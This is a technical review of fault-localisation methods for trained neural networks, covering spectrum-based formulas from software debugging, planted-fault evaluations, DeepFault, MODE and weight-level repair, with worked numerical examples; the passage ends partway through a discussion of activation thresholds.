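# Locating faults in trained neural networks: statistical, gradient and influence-function methods

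## What a fault in a trained network is and how locating one is tested

Fault localisation means ranking the parts of a program, or of a neural network, by how likely they are to be responsible for a failure. Programmers use it to decide which lines of code to read first when a test fails. Since about 2018, researchers have also applied it to trained neural networks, where the parts are neurons and numerical weights. They usually want to correct a particular kind of error without retraining the whole network. A localisation method ranks the parts by giving each one a suspiciousness score. Some methods compute the score by counting how often a neuron is active when the network fails. Others use derivatives, estimates of the influence of training examples, or experiments in which a researcher changes a part and observes the output. The methods need independent tests because every ranking has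 a top entry, even if that part is unrelated to the error.

### A small classifier and its errors

Sohn, Kang and Yoo (2019), who developed *Arachne*, an early method for repairing weights directly, trained a network small enough to describe in full. Its input is a 28-by-28-pixel greyscale picture of a piece of clothing from Fashion-MNIST, a standard collection of 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images in ten categories. Each of the 100 neurons in the first layer receives all 784 pixel values. A neuron multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products and a constant of its own, and usually passes the sum through a fixed non-linear function. The result is the neuron's activation. The second layer has ten neurons, one per category, which weight and add the 100 activations in the same way. A final step called softmax turns the ten sums into probabilities, and the network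 predicts the category with the highest probability. The two layers have 79,400 weights in total.

Training sets those weights using a loss, a number that measures how wrong an output is. For this classifier, the loss on one image is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network gives the right category. In an invented example, the network gives a picture of a shirt a probability of 0.30 for "shirt" and 0.55 for "T-shirt". The loss is −ln 0.30, about 1.20. If the probability for "shirt" were 0.90, the loss would be about 0.11.

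The gradient of a weight is the rate at which the loss changes as the weight changes. For a weight in the second layer, it is the activation of the hidden neuron that feeds the weight, multiplied by the predicted probability of the category the weight leads to, or by that probability minus 1 if the category is correct. If a hidden neuron has activation 2, its weight into "T-shirt" has gradient 2 × 0.55 = 1.1, and its weight into "shirt", the correct category, has gradient 2 × (0.30 − 1) = −1.4. Lowering the first weight or raising the second would reduce the loss. Training goes through all the images repeatedly, moving every weight a small step in the direction that reduces the loss. Backpropagation computes the gradients layer by layer, starting from the output.

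The trained network classified 95.69% of its training images and 89.30% of its test images correctly. It mislabelled 1,070 of the 10,000 test images, most often by labelling shirts as T-shirts, which happened about 130 times. Researchers in this field call the inputs a network gets wrong negative inputs and those it gets right, here 8,930 test images, positive inputs.

### Failure and fault

Software engineers distinguish a failure, which is a wrong output, from a fault, which is the defect in the program that produced it. In ordinary code, a failure is good evidence of a fault. If a tax program returns the wrong sum, some statement in it is wrong, and a person who knows the rules can recognise that statement on sight. The mislabelled shirt is a failure, but it is far from clear that any of the weights that produced the label should be called a fault.

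Sohn and colleagues ask whether a network that misbehaves can be said to contain a fault, since such errors are expected in machine learning. They leave the question open and use the word "fault" for convenience. Wardat, Le and Rajan (2021) likewise note in *DeepLocalize* that a wrong classification need not mean a bug, because no trained network can guarantee to be right every time. In industrial practice, repair therefore involves choosing which failures to fix. *An Experience Report on Regression-Free Repair of Deep Neural Network Model* (2025) assumes that some tests will fail and reserves repair for failures that would cause a significant business loss.

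Nobody wrote the weights of a trained network, and there is no list of correct values to check them against. If a programmer types "less than" where the specification has "at most", the code departs from the specification, but no specification gives the right value for a weight of 0.37. Humbatova, Kim and colleagues (2024) note in *An Empirical Study of Fault Localisation Techniques for Deep Learning* that training again with exactly the same settings can give a slightly different network. Shuffling the 100 hidden neurons of the clothing classifier, and moving their weights along with them, doesn't change its outputs for any picture.

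Weights also act jointly. In the shirt example, every hidden neuron with a non-zero activation has a non-zero gradient on its weights into both "T-shirt" and "shirt", so a small change to any of these weights would help a little. Identifying a few of them as faulty requires a further criterion, which differs between methods.

The literature mostly does not discuss what a fault in a trained network is. *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* (You, Mo and colleagues, 2025) collected 36 methods and reports that the approaches it selected consistently define faults as incorrect predictions, which does not distinguish a fault from a failure. Methods that work on single neurons also assume that badly trained neurons cause the errors. *DeepFault* (2019), for instance, treats the neurons with the highest suspiciousness scores as more likely to have been "trained unsatisfactorily",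 but the score alone cannot confirm this hypothesis. A more modest reading is that the responsible weights are those whose change would correct the predictions on the negative inputs without altering those on the positive ones. On that reading, a fault exists only relative to a set of inputs and the kind of change allowed.

The code that trains a network can also contain ordinary faults, and a separate line of research, also called fault localisation, looks for them. One of the programs that Wardat and colleagues took from the programmers' forum Stack Overflow used the wrong loss function for a classification task and lacked activation functions in two layers, and the network did not learn. Their tool, which monitors numerical values during training, detected 34 of 40 buggy programs and located the cause in 21. *Fault Localisation and Repair for DL Systems* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues,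 2025) lists sixteen such mistakes, including a wrong learning rate (the size of the training steps) and a wrong batch size. The best earlier tool found on average 31% of the known faults, or 61% once the researchers also accepted alternative fixes that worked equally well; the language model GPT-4 reached 91%. Random search often did better than the most advanced repair tool from software engineering. In the terminology of You and colleagues, this work is program repair, whereas model repair changes the weights of a trained network. What follows covers only model repair.

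### Planting a fault and looking for it

A localisation method can be tested by creating a fault at a known place and checking whether the method finds it. Natural errors don't allow this test, because no one can point to their true location. Checking one method against another is circular, as Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) explain in *LACUNA*, because it measures whether the two methods agree, and both may be wrong.

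Sohn and colleagues tested their method by planting a fault in a single weight. They drew the weight at random from those with an above-average gradient to the output, added random noise to it until at least 0.1% of the test inputs changed their predicted category, and checked how high their method ranked it. They repeated this 30 times. They measured performance by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which here is the probability that the planted weight ranks above another weight drawn at random. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one about 0.5. On the clothing classifier, their method scored 0.9945, a ranking by gradient alone 0.9237, and a random order 0.4726.

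An AUC of 0.9945 makes the method look more precise than it is. Among 79,400 weights, it means that about 440 others rank above the planted one on average, but Arachne then changes only about eight weights in this network. The choice of target also matters, because a weight with an above-average gradient is easier to find with any score that uses gradients. Sohn and colleagues concede that real misbehaviour comes from several weights acting together, so each will have a smaller effect than in their experiment.

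Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, planted something more like learned content. They used 156 sentences defining things that became known in 2021, after their language models' training data ended. For each sentence, they trained a fresh copy of the model to memorise it while letting only a random 1% (in another version 0.1%) of certain weight vectors change. Each vector belongs to one neuron, so a method succeeds if it identifies the neurons whose vectors could change. In the smallest model, GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, the best method recovered 49.5% of the planted neurons when selecting 1% of the neurons in each layer, while a score based on activations recovered 3.0%.

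These recall figures are meaningful only when compared with random choice. Naming 1% of the neurons at random recovers 1.0% of the planted ones, so the activation score did three times better than chance, even though its recall looks poor. Naming 5% at random recovers 5%, and a longer list raises any method's recall. Planting faults cannot show whether natural errors resemble planted ones. A planted fault comes from one deliberate change in a place the researchers chose, whereas the confusion of shirts with T-shirts built up over the whole of training.

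### Intervening on the located part

In an intervention, one sets, removes or replaces an activation or a weight and records what changes. For example, one could set a suspected neuron's activation to zero in the clothing classifier and rerun it on the 130 misclassified shirts. If the network now classifies some of them as shirts, the neuron contributed to those errors. This test doesn't require a fault planted at a known location, so it can be used on errors that arose naturally.

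Chang and colleagues used removal to test localisation on passages that language models had memorised during their original training. They switched off the located neurons and measured how much of the passage the model could still reproduce. In Pythia-6.9B, a 6.9-billion-parameter model, switching off the 0.5% of neurons identified by their best method made the model forget 57.7% of the target words and word fragments on average. They preferred removal to editing because removal leaves little freedom to change a model's behaviour, so it should succeed only where the localisation is good. An edit that adjusts weights by gradients may succeed even in the wrong place.

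Showing that a neuron contributes to an error does not show that it is the fault. A neuron that responds to sleeves may affect how the network classifies coats and correctly labelled shirts as well as the shirts it misreads, so switching it off would disturb all three. Chang and colleagues therefore measured the effect on other memorised passages, and found that every method damaged those too. The test can also miss neurons that do contribute. If either of two neurons is enough to change the answer, removing only one has no effect, so testing each alone wrongly rules out both. The random comparison is needed because a network may suffer from losing any half per cent of its neurons. The located neurons are special only to the extent that removing them does more than removing the same number at random from the same layers.

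### Repairing only the located part

If the goal is a better network, the natural test is to change only the located weights and count how many predictions become right or wrong. The repair rate is the share of initially wrong predictions that the change corrects. The break rate is the share of initially right predictions that it makes wrong. These rates are shares of very different totals. If a repair of the clothing classifier corrected all 130 misread shirts at a break rate of 1.5%, it would spoil about 134 other pictures and leave the network slightly less accurate.

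In practice, a repair can spoil more predictions than it corrects. *RepTran* (Ishimoto, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) repaired an image classifier based on the transformer, the architecture that also underlies language models. For one confusion between two classes in the CIFAR-100 image collection, the repair corrected 20 of the 21 test errors (95.2%). It also made the network misclassify about 80 of the roughly 9,100 test images it had got right (0.9%). Such a repair would be a poor way to raise accuracy, but it may be worthwhile when one error is much worse than the others. Sohn and colleagues give the example of a stop sign read as a speed limit.

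The counting has to use inputs that played no part in the repair. Ishimoto and colleagues keep separate sets for training, repair and testing, and You and colleagues criticise earlier work that took its repair data from the test set. It also needs random controls with the same number of weights, because a search with more weights at its disposal can fix more errors wherever those weights are. Ishimoto and colleagues report these averages over 18 sets of errors:

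| Weights chosen by | Number of weights | Repair rate | Break rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| RepTran | 472 | 74.7% | 1.5% |
| Random choice | 472 | 8.3% | 0.2% |
| Arachne | 11 on average | 17.1% | 0.2% |
| Random choice | 11 | 0.5% | 0.0% |

Both methods clearly beat random selections of the same size. Every row draws its weights from the network's final block, so the figures support the choice of weights within that block but don't test the choice of block. The margin over random selection can also be much smaller. On the clothing classifier, changing the weights that Arachne selected repaired 8.7% of the targeted errors, while changing eight random weights repaired 5.4% with less breakage. Most of that success evidently came from the search for new values. The result does not generalise, since random weights repaired less than 2% on the two other image collections in the experiment, but it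 would have gone unnoticed without the random control. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) adds another useful control, which lets all the model's components change, to test whether restricting the repair to a located part helps at all.

A successful repair does not prove that the repaired weights caused the error. Boglioni and colleagues planted the personal details of invented people in known weights of language models, then applied unlearning methods, which remove specific information from a trained model. In their test with email addresses, the most effective existing method suppressed the information almost as well as a control that was given the true location. However, the weights the existing method changed matched that location with an AUC of only 0.515, hardly better than chance.

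Finding the right place does not guarantee a better repair. In *Storage Is Not Strategy*, Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026) planted facts in known sets of parameters and located those sets with an AUC of 0.981. When they compared places to apply an unlearning update, the storage location was the better choice for 17 of 36 facts, about what chance would give. Updating through low-rank adaptation, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged, worked better in 35 of the 36 cases, so a rule that ignored location would have chosen better.

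## Ranking program statements by test results, before 2018

Researchers took the first formulas for scoring neurons from software debugging, where programmers use them to rank program statements. A programmer who has repaired a program can usually identify the faulty statements, so software engineers could test these rankings on real faults as well as planted ones. Their experiments show how far to trust a ranking based only on counts.

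### From test runs to a ranked list

Spectrum-based fault localisation needs a program and a set of tests, at least one of which fails. A tool runs each test and records which statements the program executes and whether the result is right. For each statement, it counts the failing and passing tests that execute it and the failing and passing tests that do not. These four counts are the statement's hit spectrum. A formula converts them into a suspiciousness score, and the tool lists the statements from highest to lowest score.

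A faulty statement should run often when the program fails and seldom when it succeeds. In the formulas below, f and p are the numbers of failing and passing tests that execute a statement, and F and P are the total numbers of failing and passing tests. The numbers of failing and passing tests that do not execute the statement are therefore F − f and P − p.

### Tarantula, Ochiai and D*

Jones, Harrold and Stasko introduced Tarantula in 2002, as a way of colouring lines of code on a screen:

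Tarantula = (f/F) ÷ (f/F + p/P)

The score for a program statement compares the share of failing tests that execute it with the share of passing tests that do. Using shares rather than counts keeps the passing tests, which are usually far more numerous, from dominating the score. The score is 1 if only failing tests execute the statement, 0 if only passing tests do, and 0.5 if the two shares are equal.

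Ochiai comes from zoology, and Abreu, Zoeteweij and van Gemund applied it to programs in 2007:

Ochiai = f ÷ √(F × (f + p))

This score is the geometric mean of f/F, the share of all failures in which the statement runs, and f/(f + p), the share of the statement's runs that fail. It is high only when both fractions are fairly high.

Wong and colleagues published D* in 2014. The star stands for an exponent, here written k:

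D* = fᵏ ÷ (p + F − f)

The denominator counts the passing tests that execute the statement and the failing tests that do not, since both suggest that the statement is not faulty. The exponent gives extra weight to failing tests that execute it. Software studies mostly set the exponent to 2, while *DeepFault*, which later applied all three formulas to neurons, used 3.

Suppose 10 of 100 tests fail. Statement A runs in 8 failing and 18 passing tests. Statement B runs in 2 failing tests and no passing ones. Statement C, at the start of the program, runs in every test.

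| Statement | Failing tests (of 10) | Passing tests (of 90) | Tarantula | Ochiai | D* (exponent 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 18 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 25.6 |
| B | 2 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.45 | 1 |
| C | 10 | 90 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 11.1 |

Tarantula ranks B above A, while Ochiai and D* rank A above B. No passing test runs B, and Tarantula gives its maximum score to every such statement, whether two or all ten of the failing tests run it. Ochiai and D* also lower B's score for the eight failing tests that did not run it. The two Ochiai scores are close because A runs in 80% of the failing tests but only 31% of its runs fail, while B runs in 20% of the failing tests and all its runs fail. The wide gap under D* comes mostly from the exponent. With an exponent of 1, A would score 0.40 and B 0.25.

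The right order depends on the faults in the program. If a single faulty statement causes all ten failures, it must run in all ten failing tests, so neither A nor B can be the fault. If there are two faults, and B runs in exactly the two failing tests where A does not, both statements may be faulty.

### The search for a best formula

In *A Theoretical Analysis of the Risk Evaluation Formulas for Spectrum-Based Fault Localization*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2013) compared formulas by mathematical proof. They call one formula better than another if it never ranks the faulty statement lower, whatever the program, tests and fault. Among 30 formulas, they found two groups that none of the others could beat. In *No Pot of Gold at the End of Program Spectrum Rainbow*, Yoo, Xie and colleagues (2014) extended the analysis to every possible formula. They showed that, for a program with one fault,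 a formula is unbeatable, or "maximal", exactly when it ranks the statements that run in every failing test above all other statements.

Tarantula, Ochiai and D* don't meet this condition. All three rank A above C, although if the program has only one fault, it could be in C but not in A. The formula Op2, f − p/(P + 1), meets the condition. The fraction is always less than 1, so one additional failing run outweighs any number of passing runs. Op2 scores C at 9.0, A at 7.8 and B at 2.0.

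Maximal formulas can still differ in how they order the statements that run in every failing test. Op2 ranks those with fewer passing runs higher. That is usually sensible, but a faulty statement can run without causing a failure. In an example program by Yoo and colleagues, a condition checks whether 2x − y is negative when it should check whether x − y is. For many values of x and y the answer is the same, and the test passes. The faulty statement may therefore have more passing runs than a correct one, and a formula that ranks them the other way would then do better. By constructing such cases, Yoo and colleagues proved that no formula is better than all others. COINSE's *Human competitiveness of GP* (2017), a note from Yoo's research group on the journal version of the proof, describes a growing set of maximal formulas, each better on some faults and worse on others. Even a formula that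 counts failing runs and ignores passing tests is maximal, so being maximal is a weak recommendation.

Le, Thung and Lo (2013) tested the theory experimentally and found that Ochiai did better than the formulas the theory favours, although the difference was not statistically significant for two of them. They attribute this result to an assumption of the theory that many practical settings do not satisfy.

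### Artificial and real faults

Most early comparisons used artificial faults, made by altering correct programs. Pearson, Campos and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluating and improving fault localization*, tested whether the results carry over to programmers' real mistakes. They took 310 real faults from Defects4J, a collection of faults in open-source Java programs, each with the programmers' own repair. They also made 2,995 artificial faults by automatically applying small changes, such as replacing a plus with a minus, to the statements that the programmers had repaired. They scored each method by dividing the rank of the faulty statement by the number of statements in the program, so a score of 0.04 in a program of 10,000 statements corresponds to rank 400.

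| Method | Mean score, artificial faults | Mean score, real faults |
|---|---|---|
| D* (exponent 2) | 0.0510 | 0.0404 |
| Ochiai | 0.0514 | 0.0405 |
| Tarantula | 0.0569 | 0.0429 |
| Op2 | 0.0503 | 0.0476 |
| Metallaxis | 0.0432 | 0.0753 |
| MUSE | 0.0781 | 0.2061 |

Op2 ranked first of the four formulas on artificial faults and last on real ones. The single-fault theory may explain part of this, since real repairs usually change several statements. It cannot explain all of it, because the methods ranked differently on real and artificial faults even when the faults were confined to one line.

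Metallaxis and MUSE change a statement slightly, rerun the tests and record which outcomes change. This approach suits artificial faults, because a fault made by one small change can often be undone exactly by another, but almost no real fault in the study could be undone this way. About 10% of the real faults involved statements that the tools could not change, and the tools ranked those statements last. Metallaxis still ranked the fault slightly higher than the other methods did in most real cases, but a minority of very bad results worsened its average.

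Pearson and colleagues also checked ten published claims that one method outperforms another. Seven held on the artificial faults, most with negligible differences. None held on the real faults. Four were reversed, and the other six showed no significant difference. After accounting for differences between faults, the choice of formula explained at most 2% of the remaining variation in scores, so the dispute over A and B matters less in practice than one would expect from the arithmetic.

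These rankings often leave the faulty statement outside the top ten. In an earlier survey that Pearson and colleagues cite, 98% of practitioners considered a tool useful only if the fault appeared in the top ten. D* placed at least one faulty statement there for 39% of 395 real faults, and all the faulty statements for 23%. *A Study on Different Spectra in Fault Localization* (Hamparsomian and Chaim, 2025) reported similar figures for 319 faulty versions from the same collection. Ochiai and Tarantula both put the faulty line in the top ten in 41% of cases, and first in only 3%.

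These results suggest that testing methods on faults planted in a neural network, such as noise added to one weight, may not reliably show which method works best on errors that arise in training. This is especially likely if a method resembles the procedure that created the fault.

### Programmers and repair tools

A good rank is useful only if someone can act on it. In *Are Automated Debugging Techniques Actually Helping Programmers?* (2011), Parnin and Orso tested whether graduate students could. In the main experiment, 24 students had 30 minutes each to find and fix two faults, one in a 2,403-line Tetris game and one in NanoXML, a 4,408-line library that reads structured text files. One group had a list ranked by Tarantula for Tetris and only ordinary debugging tools for NanoXML, and the other group had the reverse.

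With the list, students took on average 12 minutes 42 seconds for Tetris, against 14:14 without it. For NanoXML, the times were 20:16 and 22:30. Neither difference was statistically significant. Among the ten students who completed both tasks, the list reduced the time for Tetris from 14:28 to 8:51, a significant difference. However, the researchers formed this subgroup afterwards, according to how well the students had done, which weakens the evidence.

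Ten more students then received the list for both tasks. For some of them, Parnin and Orso moved the faulty Tetris statement down from 7th to 35th place and the faulty NanoXML statement up from 83rd to 16th. Neither change had a significant effect, and the students with the better NanoXML list were slower, at 18:30 against 15:12. With so few participants, the study could have detected only a large effect. Judging by the logs, rank may have mattered little partly because four students made up for the worse Tetris list by opening the third-ranked statement, which was in the same function as the fault.

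The students also rarely recognised the fault on sight. In the main experiment, ten of them clicked on the faulty statement, but only one stopped using the list there. The others continued for another ten minutes on average. The list may still have helped students avoid repairs that only hid the failure. Several students without it made the Tetris failure disappear by changing the code that rotates pieces, but left the actual fault, a wrong setting for the square piece. Nobody who used the list for Tetris proposed that kind of repair. The study covers only two faults, in code that the students did not know. Orso later worked with Li, Zhu and colleagues on an interactive method that uses feedback from the programmer (*Enlightened Debugging*, 2018).

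An automatic repair tool doesn't need to understand a statement before changing it, so it may use a ranking differently. Pearson and colleagues cite evidence that such tools work best when they consider only the 200 most suspicious statements, and D* placed at least one faulty statement among those in 82% of cases. The distances between scores can matter as well as their order. GenProg, which repairs programs by trying random changes, uses the scores to decide how often to change each statement. Yoo and colleagues report an experiment in which GenProg found more repairs with the Jaccard formula, f/(F + p), than with Op2, although Op2 is better in the theoretical sense. Among statements that run in every failing test, Op2's scores differ by less than 1, however large F is. Jaccard can separate such statements much more widely, so GenProg concentrates its changes on fewer of them.

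### Correlation and program structure

A statement may run mainly in failing tests without contributing to the failures. Statistical debugging, which developed alongside spectrum-based localisation, addressed part of this problem. Liblit, Naik and colleagues (2005), in *Scalable Statistical Bug Isolation*, recorded conditions inside a program, such as "this pointer is null" or "this function returned a negative number". They designed the method for software in everyday use. Each run checked only a random sample of the conditions to keep the program fast, and the researchers pooled reports from many runs.

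For each condition, Liblit and colleagues took the failure rate among runs in which it was true and subtracted the failure rate among all runs that reached it. Suppose that a program crashes in 10 of 100 runs, always because it could not open a file. The program checks in every run whether the file pointer is null, and this is true only in the 10 runs that crash, so the difference is 1.00 − 0.10 = 0.90. Only those 10 runs reach the code that handles the missing file, where a counter is always zero. The condition that the counter is zero therefore has a difference of 1.00 − 1.00 = 0. Tarantula would give every statement in that code the maximum score. To find further faults, they removed the runs in which the top-ranked condition was true and ranked the other conditions again using the remaining runs.

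Baah, Podgurski and Harrold (2010) made the argument more general in *Causal Inference for Statistical Fault Localization*. A program's structure determines which statements run together, so a correct statement can correlate with failure. Statisticians call this confounding, which occurs when a third factor influences both the supposed cause and the effect.

Suppose 40 of 100 tests enter a branch whose first statement is faulty, and 10 of them fail. The other 60 tests pass. Later in the branch, a second condition sends 20 of the 40 tests through a correct statement, D, and 5 of those 20 fail. Of the tests that execute D, 25% fail, compared with about 6% (5 of 80) of those that do not. Tarantula gives both D and the faulty statement a score of 0.75, while Ochiai gives D 0.35 and the faulty statement 0.50. Yet D has no effect on whether tests fail, because among the tests that enter the branch,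 5 of 20 fail with D and 5 of 20 fail without it.

Baah and colleagues corrected for this with a regression that accounts for whether each test reached the condition controlling the statement. In the example, this means comparing only the tests that reached that condition. D's estimated effect is then zero. All 100 tests reach the condition that controls the faulty statement, and the failure rate is 25% among tests that run the statement and 0% among the rest, so its estimated effect is 0.25. The second condition runs in the same 40 tests as the faulty statement and also receives 0.25. With this correction, D no longer looks suspicious, but statements that always run together still cannot be separated. The correction also relies on a map of the program's control flow, which does not capture the confounding that values passed between statements can cause.

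### Assumptions that a neural network strains

The counts depend on each part of the program either running in a test or not. In the clothing classifier, every neuron computes a number for every picture. If computing a number counted as running, every neuron would have the same counts as statement C, and each formula would give them all the same score. To use the formulas, someone must first decide how large an activation must be for the neuron to count as active. Weights have the same problem, since all of them are present for every input.

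The formulas also work best when faults are few and local. Many software faults are not local. Pearson and colleagues cite a finding that 76% of real repairs span several statements. When a program has several faults, one can also hide another in the ranking. *Improving Spectrum-Based Localization of Multiple Faults by Iterative Test Suite Reduction* (2023) describes a method that repeatedly reduces the set of tests to reveal hidden faults. On programs with injected faults and on 326 versions with up to 14 real faults, the method cut the effort wasted on correct code by 30% to 90% compared with the best single formula. In the clothing classifier, the fault may be spread much more widely, because any number of its 79,400 weights may contribute slightly to the confusion of shirts with T-shirts. Confounding is also harder to avoid in the classifier, because all the neurons in a layer receive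 the same inputs and many will be active together.

About 30% of real repairs add code that the programmer had left out. Yoo and colleagues exclude such faults from their theory because missing statements cannot run, but Pearson and colleagues could still list the places where the missing code might go. If the clothing classifier never learned a feature that distinguishes shirts from T-shirts, a ranking of its existing neurons cannot include that feature.

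## Counting active neurons in failures and successes, from 2018

*MODE* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2018), an early method for finding faulty neurons, compared the features that matter when a network is right with those that matter when it is wrong, and used the difference to choose new training images. It did not need to define when a neuron counts as active. A year later, *DeepFault* set a threshold for activity and applied the software formulas directly.

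### Choosing training images from internal differences

MODE starts with one category that the network handles badly. The category is under-fitted if accuracy on it is low for both training and test images, and over-fitted if accuracy is much higher in training than in testing. Nobody can compute the best accuracy a given network could reach, so Ma and colleagues count any improvement in test accuracy as a repair.

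The method first chooses a hidden layer to examine. It cuts the network off after the first hidden layer, freezes the remaining weights, attaches a new output layer and trains only that layer. It then repeats this with two hidden layers, three, and so on. For an under-fitted category, it stops when one more layer hardly changes the results, and chooses the layer before that one. For an over-fitted category, it works backwards from the output. Very early layers are unsuitable because many categories share their features. In very late layers, many features may each contribute a little to the error, so none stands out.

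MODE then uses the weights of the new output layer to measure each neuron's importance. A neuron with a large positive weight to the digit "1" favours that answer when active, and one with a negative weight counts against it. The weights, scaled to lie between −1 and 1, form a heat map of the layer. MODE makes one map for pictures that the network correctly labels "1" and another for pictures of other digits that it mislabels "1", then subtracts the first map from the second. A neuron with an importance of 0.2 in the first map and 0.9 in the second would get 0.7, which marks it as faulty. Ma and colleagues do not make clear how one set of retrained weights yields a separate map for each group of pictures.

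This importance is not a gradient, because a neuron can be decisive for a prediction even when small changes to its weights have almost no effect.

To choose new training pictures, the method multiplies each neuron's activation by its value in the difference map and adds up the products. For an under-fitted "1", it gives priority to pictures of that digit in which the misleading features are weak. It mixes each selected picture with three random ones, because too many selected pictures can make the network over-fit and lower its accuracy.

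In tests on fifteen networks for handwritten digits and clothing, about seven minutes of retraining on selected pictures raised average accuracy on the worst category from 75% to 93%. Artificial pictures from generative networks raised it only to 85%, after 78 minutes. For three other tasks, Ma and colleagues used a better control, drawing the same number of pictures at random from the same reserve. In a face-recognition network, accuracy on an over-fitted category rose from 65% to 84% with selected pictures and to 72% with random ones. Accuracy on an under-fitted category rose from 64% to 86% with selected pictures and to 70% with random ones.

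The selection evidently finds useful pictures. It is less certain that the neurons behind it are faulty, because retraining can change weights throughout the network. One way to test the neurons would be to shuffle the difference map's values among them and repeat the selection. The closest experiment compared layers. In four networks with five layers each, the layer that MODE chose gave the best accuracy after retraining. Ma and colleagues considered it impossible to repair a network by changing its weights directly, the way a programmer changes a line of code. Even so, You and colleagues list MODE among the neuron-level methods, which typically change weights directly.

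### A hit spectrum for each neuron

In *DeepFault*, a neuron is active on an input if its activation exceeds a preset threshold. The tool runs a set of test inputs and builds a hit spectrum for each neuron, treating an active neuron like an executed program statement. It counts separately for each category because inputs of one category tend to activate the same neurons. A digit classifier therefore gets one ranking for pictures of 4 and another for pictures of 7.

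Suppose that a network misreads 34 of 1,000 pictures of 4. One of its neurons is active on 20 of the misread pictures and on 87 of the 966 that the network reads correctly. Another is active on every picture. The three formulas from software debugging, with an exponent of 3 for D*, give these scores:

| Neuron | Active on misread pictures (of 34) | Active on correctly read pictures (of 966) | Tarantula | Ochiai | D* |
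|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective | 20 | 87 | 0.87 | 0.33 | 79 |
| Always active | 34 | 966 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 41 |

All three formulas rank the selective neuron first. When two neurons have the same score, *DeepFault* ranks the one nearer the output first, on the grounds that deeper layers represent the input more meaningfully.

The tool scores only hidden neurons. It treats the input neurons as correct because they just hold the pixel values, and it leaves out the output neurons because they only combine values from the last hidden layer. The clothing classifier described earlier has 1,000 weights leading into its output neurons, and because the tool doesn't score those neurons, it could never identify any of these weights as the place to make a repair.

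The ranking of hidden neurons does not identify which weights are at fault. Each hidden neuron in the clothing classifier has 784 incoming weights, and a hit spectrum cannot distinguish between them. The ranking also favours neurons that are active when the network fails. If the network misreads a 4 because a neuron that should have responded stayed inactive, that neuron gets a low score, although its weights may be the ones to change. Software rankings have a similar problem with code that a programmer left out.

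### Exciting the suspicious neurons

*DeepFault* tested its rankings by altering correctly classified pictures to excite the selected neurons. For each pixel, the procedure computes how fast each selected neuron's activation would rise if the pixel became brighter, then averages these gradients over the selected neurons. It then uses gradient ascent, shifting every pixel in the direction that raises the activations, by at most a tenth of the pixel's range. If the network misclassifies many of the altered pictures, *DeepFault* takes this as evidence that the selected neurons are faulty.

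The experiment used three networks trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and three trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures of ten kinds of object. The MNIST networks had 150 or 160 hidden neurons and were 95.0% to 96.6% accurate, while the CIFAR-10 networks were 70.1% to 76.1% accurate. For each formula, the researchers created 100 pictures per setting. They compared these with 500 pictures that excited randomly chosen neurons, which were spread over the layers in a similar way to the suspicious neurons. The table gives the share of created pictures that the network still classified correctly, so a lower figure means more new errors.

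| Network | Neurons excited | Tarantula | Ochiai | D* | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First digit network | 1 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.59 |
| Second digit network | 1 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Third digit network | 1 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.39 |
| First CIFAR-10 network | 10 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| Second CIFAR-10 network | 10 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| Third CIFAR-10 network | 10 | 0.62 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.91 |

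Exciting only Ochiai's top-ranked neuron in the first digit network left 16% of the predictions correct, compared with 59% for a random neuron. Tarantula beat random choice in every row of the table. D* did no better than random on CIFAR-10, and Ochiai hardly differed from random in the third CIFAR-10 network.

*DeepFault* attributes the failure of D* to its preference for neurons in early layers, which have less effect on the output. Another possible reason is that D* cubes the number of failures in which a neuron is active, which can outweigh the penalty for being active in successes. In the example above, the network failed on 34 of 1,000 pictures. If it failed on 300, as the first CIFAR-10 network does on average for each category, and the selective neuron was active in the same proportions of failures and successes as before, that neuron would score about 29,000 and the neuron that is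 always active would score about 39,000. Tarantula and Ochiai would still rank the selective neuron first. This explanation fits the finding that D* works on accurate networks and fails on inaccurate ones, but *DeepFault* does not test it.

Altering correctly classified pictures to excite even one random neuron made the first digit network misclassify 41% of them. The distances that *DeepFault* reports between original and altered digits imply that about 400 of the 784 pixels changed by a tenth, the most the limit allows. A change that large can make a small network misclassify a picture whichever neuron it is meant to excite.

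The advantage over random choice also grew with the number of neurons, but this may have little to do with faults. In the first digit network, accuracy was 75% with ten random neurons and 59% with ten suspicious ones. In the third, it was 87% and 39%. Averaging the gradients of unrelated neurons partly cancels them out, because they change the same pixels in different ways. This happens less with neurons that respond to similar pictures, since their gradients are similar. The suspicious neurons may be alike in this way, because when the researchers excited only the top few, the next few usually became more active too. The results for a single neuron avoid this problem because they involve no averaging across neurons.

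The experiment in *DeepFault* doesn't establish the paper's conclusion that the selected neurons have insufficiently trained weights. It altered only pictures that the network had classified correctly, so the errors on the altered pictures are new. The first digit network made about 340 errors on the original test pictures, but *DeepFault* did not examine whether the selected neurons contributed to any of them.

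A well-trained neuron could easily pass the test. For example, a neuron might respond to the closed loop at the top of a 9. It would be inactive on most pictures of 4 and active on the badly written ones that the network reads as 9, so it would rank high among the suspicious neurons for 4. Changing a clearly written 4 to excite this neuron would add traces of a loop, and the prediction would change to 9. The same response to loops helps the network recognise real 9s. The comparison with random neurons shows that the counts can find neurons that influence the prediction, but not that those neurons are defective. A direct test would switch off the selected neurons on the original failures, or adjust their weights, and count how many predictions became right. *DeepFault* left repair to future work.

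### Where to set the threshold

The counts depend on the activation threshold, for which *DeepFault* gives no value. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0.9 and 0.8 on two failures and 0.3 on each of eight successes. With a threshold of 0, the neuron is active in 100% of the failures and 100% of the successes, so its Tarantula score is 1 ÷ (1 + 1) = 0.5, which makes it look uninformative. With a threshold of 0.5, it is active in both failures and none of the successes, so its score is 1 ÷ (1 + 0) = 1.0, the most suspicious score possible.

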